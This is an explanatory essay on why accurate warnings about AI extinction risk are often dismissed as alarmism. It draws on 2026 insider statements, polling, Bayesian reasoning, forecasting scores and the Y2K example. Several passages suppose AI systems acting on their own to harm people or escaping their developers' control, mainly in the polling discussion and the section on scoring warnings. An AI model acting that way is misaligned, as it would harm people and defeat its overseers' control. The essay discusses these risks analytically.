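# Why accurate warnings about AI harms are often heard as alarmism

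## Warnings, risk and the charge of alarmism

A warning is a statement that a harm may happen, made so that others will take precautions. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) vary widely in the scale of the harm they describe. Some concern harms already under way, such as fraud with cloned voices, break-ins to computer networks and the loss of jobs to automation. Others concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Critics often call people who give either kind of warning alarmists.

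That reply was especially prominent in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, still an Anthropic employee, answered that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the risk at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, reproduced both posts and disputed them in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Within a week, President Trump declared that he was himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

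### What a warning claims

Every warning includes claims about probability, severity and time, though often only by implication. Emergency services exchange alerts about floods, storms and other hazards in a standard format, the Common Alerting Protocol, which records the three separately. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol v1.2* (2010) offers the format as a template for effective warnings. The World Meteorological Organization's *CAP Alert Elements*, a guide to the fields, has separate entries for urgency, severity and certainty. "Extreme" severity means an extraordinary threat to life or property. "Likely" means a probability of at least 50 percent, and "possible" means anything less. A forecaster can therefore issue an alert that is extreme in severity but only possible in certainty, and the reader can tell the two ratings apart.

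Ordinary speech runs these together. "AI could kill us all" is perfectly clear about severity, silent about time, and close to silent about probability, since "could" covers everything from one in a million to near certainty. Hubinger's version fills in the blanks. On the forecaster's sheet it would be extreme and, unless he puts the chance above half, only possible. Listeners easily miss this. Marcus's headline denies that AI is going to kill all humans by 2030, and somebody who puts the chance at 10 percent can agree with every word of it. (Marcus goes further in the text, and tells readers they don't need to worry about the scenario.)

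A warning can be wrong about probability, timing or severity. The danger may be real but arrive in a different decade, or it may arrive on time and do much less damage than the speaker fears. Marcus's objections cover all three. On probability, he does not believe that machines are trying to take over. On timing, he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has not arrived but presumably will. On severity, he says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last human. A reader could accept that last point and still worry about a very large catastrophe.

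A warning is accurate if the probability and severity it states or implies fit the evidence available when the speaker gave it, whether or not the harm later happens.

### Two uses of "alarmism"

Used descriptively, alarmism means warning of a danger more strongly than the evidence supports, so a charge of alarmism can be checked against the evidence. Risbey (2008), in *The new climate discourse*, did this for climate change, where scientists disagreed over whether the prevailing language was alarming or alarmist. He took strong terms such as "catastrophic", "rapid", "urgent" and "irreversible" one at a time, noted that each was imprecise, and reviewed the evidence for using it. The political scientist John Mueller makes a descriptive charge about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He compares the 10 percent estimate with older forecasts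 of doom that failed, such as the claim after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization. The charge is descriptive, whether or not the comparison is sound, because it concerns the size of the danger.

The other use is an accusation that the speaker is a schemer, a hysteric or a salesman, made with little regard to the evidence. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has attributed AI alarmism to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" timed for the election season, as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. A milder form of the accusation concerns money. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.”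 That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, observes that talk of extinction can also advertise how powerful the product is.

Whether a warning is exaggerated is a separate question from whether the person giving it is self-interested or insincere, since people can profit from saying something true and can be sincerely wrong. Critics tend to slide from one charge to the other. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) first calls the alarm "undue", a mixture of end-times hysteria and Luddism, and then explains that industry figures bring up the end of the world whenever AI drops out of the news, because investment follows attention. Readers who accept this explanation may feel that it proves the exaggeration, but a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a warning is exaggerated. Marcus keeps the two charges separate more carefully. Before arguing with Coxon, he defends him against false claims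 about how long he had worked at Anthropic and against a thread that cast him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. He also calls the description "entry-level" absurd for someone with more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. He then gives his reasons for thinking Coxon's fear of extinction is misplaced.

Accusations of alarmism seem to begin when an issue becomes political. Nerlich (2013) notes that scholars usually date the public and political phase of the climate debate from 1988, and that talk of "alarmism" emerged as soon as climate science became climate politics. One plausible reason is that warnings call for precautions, and the people who would bear the burden have a motive to scrutinize whoever gives the warning. Trump himself compared AI warnings to climate warnings when he classed AI doom with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments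 as "hoaxes".

### Risk communication, and what people mean by risk

Risk communication, the academic field that studies such warnings, took shape in the 1980s. Its early practitioners largely assumed that expert assessments of risk were objective, that lay opinions were irrational, and that their job was to persuade the public to accept the expert view. Critics later called this the deficit model, because it treats disagreement as a lack of information. Balog‐Way, McComas and Besley (2020), in *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, describe how researchers gradually replaced it with dialogue in which the audience also has a say. In 1995 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had mocked the old assumptions with a list of stages that begins with "All we have to do is get the numbers right", followed by telling people the numbers and then explaining them. Warren and Duckett (2026), in *Risk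 Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In*, find that many practitioners still work mostly within those early stages, despite abundant evidence that clearer data alone does not settle concerns or build trust.

Experts and lay people may not be measuring the same thing when they rate risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, asked several groups to rate the riskiness of thirty activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters and students both rated nuclear power the riskiest. Experts placed it far lower, and rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the lay groups did. Technical estimates of deaths per year were available for 25 of the thirty. The experts' ratings followed those estimates so closely that experts seemed to equate risk with annual deaths, while the lay ratings followed them only moderately.

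The lay ratings followed a pattern, though. Lay people's judgements of risk were closely related to how much they dreaded a hazard and how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal. Those two ratings, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the lay judgements almost perfectly. The experts' ratings were not related to any of the nine qualities the researchers asked about. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end on all of the undesirable qualities, and its risks were seen as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and catastrophic. Many respondents were also thinking about the worst case. Almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the coming year was disastrous, while the technical study of reactor safety put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) concluded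 that well-intended policies may fail if policymakers do not understand how people think about hazards.

Human extinction is hard to judge under either definition of risk. People who define risk as deaths per year have no annual toll to count, while people who define it by dread and loss of control see almost everything that made nuclear power frightening. In 1979 experts were calmer than the public, but some of the most alarming estimates of AI risk come from people who build the systems.

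### How far a warning should move a listener

Updating means changing how likely one thinks something is in response to evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the right amount. The rule is simplest in odds. (A probability of 1 in 5 is odds of 1 to 4.)

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

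Suppose the odds of a kitchen fire on a given evening are 1 to 1,000, and a smoke detector goes off in 90 percent of fires and on 1 percent of evenings without one, usually because of toast. The likelihood ratio is 90, so when the detector sounds, the odds of a fire become 90 to 1,000, a probability of about 8 percent. There is probably no fire, but it is still worth checking, because that takes a minute and a missed fire can destroy the house.

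If the same detector hangs directly above the toaster, it goes off on 10 percent of evenings without a fire. It detects fires as well as before, but the likelihood ratio drops to 9, and the probability of a fire after an alarm is under 1 percent.

How much weight people give a warning depends partly on the speaker's credibility, which is how knowledgeable and honest they think the speaker is. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for people who work on existential risk, cites the risk researcher Vincent Covello's more detailed list of factors, which includes perceived competence, objectivity and fairness. It gives the example of a lung cancer charity that has a grant from a tobacco company, whose message listeners will doubt however sound it is. If a speaker would give the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the warning has a likelihood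 ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

Motive does matter in this sense, which makes the September arguments easier to sort. Sacks attacks Coxon's honesty. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball attacks the insiders' knowledge, arguing that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Marcus accepts their honesty, taking the posts as good evidence that staff at these companies believe in the danger, but he sees less reason to think that technical skill gives them insight into how the wider world works or how wars go. On his view, a post like Hubinger's is strong evidence that insiders are frightened and much weaker evidence that they are right to be. That seems a fair reading, though people disagree about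 how much weaker the second kind of evidence is.

How a listener receives a warning depends as much on the listener's prior odds as on the speaker. Two listeners might both think Coxon's resignation is three times as probable if AI threatens extinction as if it does not. If one began at odds of 1 to 10,000, that listener ends at 3 to 10,000, which is still negligible for most purposes. If the other began at 1 to 19, or 5 percent, that listener ends at 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. Both have updated correctly, but the first will see the second as an alarmist, and the second will think the first is ignoring the warning. Another resignation would do little to bring them closer to agreement.

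### Four ways a sound warning can fail

Even an accurate warning can fail in four ways. Better evidence is the obvious remedy for only one of them, disbelief.

People whose sound warnings are not believed are commonly called Cassandras, after the daughter of King Priam of Troy in Greek myth. Apollo gave Cassandra the gift of prophecy, but when she refused his advances he cursed her so that nobody would believe her. Commentators have since applied the name widely, for instance to the investor Warren Buffett, who warned repeatedly that the stock market of the 1990s was a bubble. The label is more flattering to someone warning about AI than it looks, because Cassandra knew the future and her listeners' doubts came from a god. Someone warning about AI has a probability at best, the listeners may have decent reasons for doubt, and only hindsight can show who deserved the name.

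An audience can also accept a warning and still attack the person who gave it. Within days, others supported much of what Coxon had reported about his colleagues' beliefs. Hubinger confirmed it, OpenAI's chief scientist said something similar, and even Marcus thought there was good reason to accept it. The attacks on Coxon's employment history did not refute any of this, but they threatened the standing he would need to press for safeguards. Large numbers of people can also believe in a danger while distrusting those who describe it. Polls in 2026 find that most Americans are worried about AI and distrust the people who run AI companies.

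Another factor is salience, or how high an issue ranks among the things people consider important. Somebody can agree that AI may bring disaster and still vote based on rents. *Best practices for risk communication* cites a 1989 list of obstacles by the health communicator Elaine Bratic Arkin, several of which concern salience rather than disagreement about the facts: the public has other priorities, people underestimate their personal risk, and many find the distant future hard to picture.

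Finally, people may believe a warning, rank it high and do nothing, sometimes because there is nothing they can do. The same guide points out that a vaccination campaign, however good, cannot change the behaviour of people who cannot afford the vaccine, and a citizen who fears superintelligence has no obvious equivalent of a vaccine to get. Inaction is harder to judge in people who could act. Marcus finds it terrifying that many at the AI companies have, as he sees it, talked themselves into continuing to build a technology they consider dangerous. Hubinger wrote in his post that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one, but that he believed the company was trying its best. Someone who expects others to build the technology anyway may regard safety work inside a laboratory as the precaution itself, so whether doing that work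 counts as a failure to act depends on whether the expectation is right.

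## Whether the public believes warnings about AI

Opinion polls from 2026 mostly don't show that Americans disbelieve warnings about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, about three weeks after Coxon's resignation, 73 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". This included 38 percent who were very concerned, while only 11 percent were not concerned at all. In the same poll, 86 percent would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, which is the kind of precaution that people who give these warnings ask for.

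Other September polls found similar concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but would rather slow development than stop it. In an Economist/YouGov poll on 18–21 September, 29 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent thought it "almost certain".

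The public's main fear, however, differs somewhat from the one Coxon and Hubinger described. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent picked humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent picked autonomous AI agents harming it. Plenty of people in the larger group may worry about both, since they had to choose. But many of the 73 percent are probably thinking of a person using AI to do harm rather than an AI that escapes control.

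Much of the worry is also older than the September warnings. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that the "more concerned" share rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed within two points of that since. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited. Among adults under 30, however, the "more concerned" share rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026.

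Opinion on the speed of AI development didn't visibly jump after Coxon's post either. In February 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). On 24–28 September the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults much the same thing, and 64 percent answered "too fast", as Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported. The comparison is a little worse than it looks for anyone hoping to find an effect. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Without the unsure, Pew's February figure becomes 75 percent. (In between, in May, 71 percent told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast.)

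In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who expected AI to bring more harm than good to their daily lives hardly changed, from 55 percent in March to 53 percent in September. YouGov's analysts did see concern rising quickly in September, so the warnings may have increased a worry that was already there, but they probably didn't create it. In the terms of Bayes' rule, Coxon's audience already had fairly high prior odds.

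### What an answer to a pollster shows

Pollsters have asked Americans about the end of humanity in at least five ways since October 2025, and the results vary widely. Besides Politico and Quinnipiac, Yahoo News and YouGov asked in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent answered somewhat or very likely, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In March 2026, YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. The online magazine The Argument asked voters in May and June whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and its director of political data presented the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

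| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 (SmarterArticles) | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, March 2026 | U.S. adults | "A technology" causing the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned, 45% not |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
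| Politico, September 2026 (Landymore) | More than 2,000 adults | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | U.S. adults | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The results of 53 percent, 27 percent in June and two-thirds in September probably differ mostly because of the wording. The samples also differ somewhat, and opinion is unlikely to have fallen and recovered that quickly. "Could potentially threaten" is easy to agree with, and concern reflects severity as well as probability, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can honestly be very concerned. "Likely" refers only to probability, and to a much higher one. Hubinger would presumably be among Quinnipiac's 73 percent, but he would be among The Argument's 27 percent only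 if he puts the chance of extinction above half.

The 27 percent, and more clearly the 17 percent who told Politico's pollsters that destruction was almost certain, hold a stronger view than the insider whose estimate of "more than 10 percent" made the news. Anyone who concluded "almost certain" from that estimate went well beyond the warning. These respondents may have their own reasons for being so pessimistic, or they may have used "almost certain" loosely to tell the pollster that they take the matter seriously. In the second case, their answers reflect mood and should not be read as probabilities.

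Respondents also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults a yes-or-no question about whether AI companies were encouraging AI's use for each of four possible aims. Large majorities said yes to replacing human workers (78 percent), giving themselves more power (78 percent), making scientific and medical advances (71 percent) and making people's tasks easier (68 percent). These aims are compatible, so the answers could all be sincere. But because large majorities accepted both the flattering and the unflattering aims, some respondents may just have been saying yes.

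The choice of answers on offer matters as well. In Politico's September poll 48 percent favoured an outright pause in AI development, with continuing to build as the apparent alternative. Quinnipiac offered four options the same month, and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 percent chose to slow down. Something similar happens with general attitudes. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, 39 percent of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025. That is well below Quinnipiac's 53 percent, but Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent took that option. (Gallup also asked about society in general, and Quinnipiac about people's daily lives.)

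So the size of the worried majority depends heavily on the question, and no single figure deserves much weight, but the polls agree more on the direction. Pew found far more concern than excitement, and Gallup found only 9 percent who think AI does more good than harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), found that 42 percent expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, 17 percent positively and 32 percent equally both ways. Two results in the table suggest less worry, partly because of their wording. YouGov's March question didn't mention AI, and The Argument's 27 percent includes only people who thought extinction likely, not those who were merely concerned about it.

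People can also tell a pollster that machines may end the human race without having to act on it. SmarterArticles emphasizes that people hear about Hubinger's estimate, mention it to others, and then ask a chatbot to draft an email. In the Yahoo News poll, 85 percent of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. But using chatbots is weak evidence that the fear is insincere, because one person giving them up would not change the odds of extinction. Many people who use AI also worry about it. In an August survey, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48 percent of daily users.

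### Concern without priority

Polls are more revealing when they make people choose between AI and their other worries. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken from 29 May to 3 June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named it as one of their top two issues.

Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. Since 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, only about 2 in 27 of them, or roughly 7 percent, put AI in their top two. Among all other voters, the share was about 4 in 73, or between 5 and 6 percent. Rounding makes both shares rough, but thinking that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

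Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think this is because the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. They expect opinion to move quickly once that happens. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationwide. There is a hint of this in his own data. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two with the most exposure to AI so far. Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI a priority. A public that waits for a crisis could still react to job losses, though late and after some harm, but it could not react to extinction.

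A voter might also have good reason to leave AI off the list. The list has room for only two issues, rent is due every month, and ranking AI first does little for a voter who thinks no candidate has a remedy. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, fears losing his job to self-driving trucks and brought up the film *Terminator* without being prompted by any statistic. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He sounds more resigned than disbelieving. A third possibility is that many of the 27 percent never believed their answer in any sense that would affect their choices. The Argument's figures fit all three explanations, which are hard to tell apart with a poll that asks each person once.

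A similar gap appears with job loss, a nearer danger. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30 percent of the 800 employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, commented that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) likewise reports that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over ten years, while 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete.

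People can expect AI to cut jobs overall and still expect to keep their own without wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one job in ten, total employment would fall sharply, and nine workers in ten would still be right to expect to keep theirs. Some of the gap also comes from wording, since Annenberg asked employed people about losing their job *or* having their hours cut because of AI, and 41 percent were worried. Personal worry is also growing. Gallup's 27 percent is seven points higher than a year earlier, and Quinnipiac's 30 percent is up from 21 percent in April 2025. The same reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody can expect it to happen only to other people. Something else must explain why those who think extinction is likely rank AI no higher than everyone else does.

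The Argument's question does not appear to have been repeated after September, so nobody can say whether the 6 percent grew. The nearest evidence suggests that AI stayed well down the list. An AP-NORC survey before the 3 November midterms put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list of voters' priorities (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). In early October, less than a month after Coxon resigned, inflation reached a new high as the top issue in the Economist/YouGov poll (YouGov, *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*, 2026). AI's share could still have doubled or tripled without changing which issues ranked highest.

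AI did become a prominent issue in some campaigns, but largely through data centers, the buildings full of computers that run it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent of adults opposed an AI data center in their own community. Given three possible reasons, 72 percent of those opponents chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. This fits Jain's explanation well. A data center is a local harm that people can see on their utility bills, which makes it partly a cost-of-living issue, and voters already cared most about the cost of living.

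### Who makes the charge of alarmism

No pollster seems to have asked Americans in 2026 whether warnings about AI are exaggerated. Politico came closest with a poll in which, Landymore reports, 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. That question is about motive, so someone could answer yes and still think the danger is real. Still, 26 percent is surprisingly low, considering that 74 percent of adults told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

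Two other results give a rough idea of how many people think the warnings are overblown. In Politico's poll, 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, which amounts to rejecting an estimate like Hubinger's. In Quinnipiac's, 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all about human survival. None of the three questions measures this directly, and the three groups may not be the same people, but each is roughly a quarter of the public. A quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people, enough to fill the replies to any warning posted online. The sceptics are still a minority, though Landymore calls them a loud one.

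The best-known accusations of alarmism in September and October came from people with a public platform, including Trump and Sacks, an investor and presidential adviser. Mueller, Pitcher and Ball made their cases in print, and Serazio made his on the commentary pages of the business magazine Fortune. Because these examples come from published articles, they can't show that ordinary people never make the charge. But polls show that such critics don't speak for most of the public. In the same month that Trump called the warnings a hoax, 60 percent of his own voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

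A politician who dismisses warnings about AI contradicts a large majority of the public. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But if only about 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues, he risks few votes by dismissing the warnings, and the person who gave them may hear much more from him than from the majority who agree.

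## How a warning can be accurate when the harm does not happen

People have good reason to warn of a terrible harm long before it becomes likely, so a warning can be accurate even if the harm never happens. If someone correctly puts the chance of a disaster at 5 percent, the disaster still fails to happen 19 times out of 20. Those 19 warnings are false alarms in the sense that the harm did not follow, but they are still accurate. People often call AI warnings alarmist because earlier forecasts of doom did not come true. Mueller argues this way when he compares the 10 percent estimate with the old prediction that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Judging warnings by their outcomes works well when the speaker said the harm was almost certain, but most warnings don't claim that.

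### The boy who cried 5 percent

An online essay, *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, rewrites Aesop's fable so that the boy, instead of lying, truthfully says there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he hears rustling in the bushes and gives the same warning, and only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all.

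The boy's defence is that a false alarm costs much less than a missed wolf. Put exactly, a precaution is worth taking when

probability of the harm × loss if it happens > cost of the precaution

The left-hand side is the expected loss. The comparison assumes that the precaution always works; if it works half the time, the left-hand side should be halved. If running to the field takes a villager one hour of work and the chance of a wolf is 5 percent, the run is worthwhile when a wolf would cause that villager a loss equal to more than 20 hours of work. The loss from a wolf that eats villagers would be much larger.

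Whether a warning is worth acting on can differ from person to person. If the boy would lose 100 hours of work to a wolf and his neighbour only 10, then at a 5 percent chance of a wolf, the boy should run and the neighbour should stay in bed. They can agree on the probability and still disagree about whether the shouting is reasonable.

The essay's real-world examples are the SARS and H1N1 outbreaks. According to the essay, people weren't wrong to warn about them, but by the time COVID-19 arrived the public had concluded that such warnings were alarmist. H1N1 is an awkward example because it did become a pandemic in 2009, though a much milder one than many had feared.

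### How much silence should count

Suppose the boy gives 20 warnings, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a wolf. Even if he is honest and well informed, the chance that no wolf ever comes is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

Silence should still count for something, because it is also what the villagers would observe if the boy exaggerated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Compare a calibrated boy, whose 5 percent warnings come true 5 percent of the time, with an exaggerator who also says 5 percent but whose wolves turn up only 0.5 percent of the time. The villagers don't know which boy they have, and they start at even odds. After ten warnings and no wolf, Bayes' rule gives

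odds that the boy is calibrated = 0.95^10 ÷ 0.995^10 = 0.599 ÷ 0.951 ≈ 0.63 to 1

That is a probability of about 39 percent, down from 50. The table continues the calculation and adds the chance of a wolf at the next warning for villagers who allow for both possibilities.

| Warnings so far, all without a wolf | Odds that the boy is calibrated | Chance of a wolf next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 2.8% |
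| 10 | 0.63 to 1 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 0.40 to 1 | 1.8% |
| 50 | 0.10 to 1 | 0.9% |

For a villager deciding whether to get up, the most important column is the last, which shows how large the loss from a wolf must be, in hours of work, for running out to be worthwhile. The threshold is about 36 hours at the start and about 45 after ten warnings without a wolf, so most people who were right to run the first time are right to run the eleventh. It takes about fifty warnings without a wolf to lower the odds that the boy is calibrated to 1 to 10. A single wolf would then bring them back to even, because a wolf is ten times as probable if the boy is calibrated.

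A confident warning loses much more credibility than a cautious one when the harm does not happen. If the boy says 90 percent and the exaggerator's true rate is 9 percent, one quiet night shifts the odds about as much as fifty quiet nights did before. So people who announced the certain end of European civilization deserve to lose credibility. Hubinger's estimate would lose little if the next decade passes safely. That outcome has a probability of a little under 0.9 on his view and nearly 1 on the view of someone who sees no danger, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.9. The 17 percent of Politico's respondents who thought destruction almost certain would lose far more credibility.

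Two things make it harder to judge AI warnings by how often the harm happens. Warnings about successive AI models often rest on the same theory of how AI becomes dangerous, so if the theory is wrong, they are all wrong. Twenty models that cause no harm may therefore be closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Also, nobody would survive to record a correct warning of human extinction, so the historical record can contain only extinction warnings that did not come true, however large the risk has been.

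### Warnings that nobody can score

Because a warning can be accurate even when the harm does not happen, it can be hard to show that one was wrong. Someone who says "5 percent" every time, or who never gives a date, can give warnings for a lifetime without clearly being wrong. For example, "AI may one day destroy us" is compatible with any number of years without a disaster.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, raise this objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. They complain that the book does not supply the plentiful evidence its title leads readers to expect. The objection is serious, although they have a stake in the answer because they founded an AI company and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

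If the theory that AI will kill everyone and the theory that it won't both predict the same ordinary years until the end, then those years are not evidence for either theory. But this leaves a problem for anyone who is very confident. A theory detailed enough to justify near certainty about superintelligence should also make some surprising predictions about the weaker systems that come first. If it makes none, it is hard to see where the confidence comes from. The problem is smaller for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, who may just be unsure which theory is right.

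A reader's comment on the wolf parable distinguishes between warning of a risk and claiming that the danger is present. If the boy means that there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf coming on any evening, villagers who panic have misunderstood him. If he shouts that there is a wolf in the village whenever he thinks the chance is above 5 percent, it is understandable if they learn to ignore him, as people ignore car alarms. Hubinger's estimate describes a standing danger, which calls for a lasting precaution, like a fence. A claim that a particular AI system is about to escape its developers' control calls for an immediate response, and somebody who often makes such claims wrongly has earned some disbelief. Another reader pointed to counter-terrorism, where officials agree in advance what each alert level requires, so that a low-level alert doesn't set off a full emergency response.

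Some people who worry about AI propose grading all the predictions a person or movement has made, rather than denouncing each danger that fails to arrive. This requires probabilities and dates, and much of its appeal is that it rewards people who supply them. A common grade is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

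When events are rare, scoring takes a long time to show who forecasts better. On a quiet night, the boy who said 5 percent scores 0.0025 and a complacent villager who said zero scores a perfect 0, so the villager has the better record until the wolf comes. Over 20 nights with one wolf, the boy's scores add up to 0.95 and the villager's to 1, a slightly better total for the boy.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on the first 38 questions to resolve, individuals did no better than a simple rule predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned improbable events that did not occur.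 Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on existential risk, so the scores can't yet be used to judge whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

The scores are more informative about the pace of AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. This is a reason to take fast progress seriously, but it doesn't show that fast progress would lead to disaster.

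### When the warning itself prevents the harm

Most warnings imply that the harm will happen unless somebody acts. If people take the warning seriously and act, they may avert the harm, and to outsiders the warning then looks exactly like a false alarm.

People still disagree about whether the year 2000 computer problem, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, was a real danger or a false alarm. Martyn Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that early programmers stored years as two digits because storage was expensive and they didn't expect their programs to last. The year 2000 would therefore appear as 00, and many programs would read it as 1900. A program that subtracts 95 from 00 to work out the age of a child born in 1995 gets minus 95 instead of 5. Programs that sorted records by date or checked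 whether a card had expired would also go wrong. As early as the late 1980s, a British supermarket reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its computer read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900.

This was more worrying than an ordinary bug because so many systems could fail at once, including chips embedded in lifts, pipelines and power stations. Some people predicted "the end of the world as we know it" so often that the phrase became an acronym, TEOTWAWKI. Governments and companies spent between $300 billion and $500 billion on checks and repairs, though Thomas admits there is little good evidence for this range. Phillimore and Davison note in *A precautionary tale* that the corporations and governments behind this effort routinely opposed precautions against global warming.

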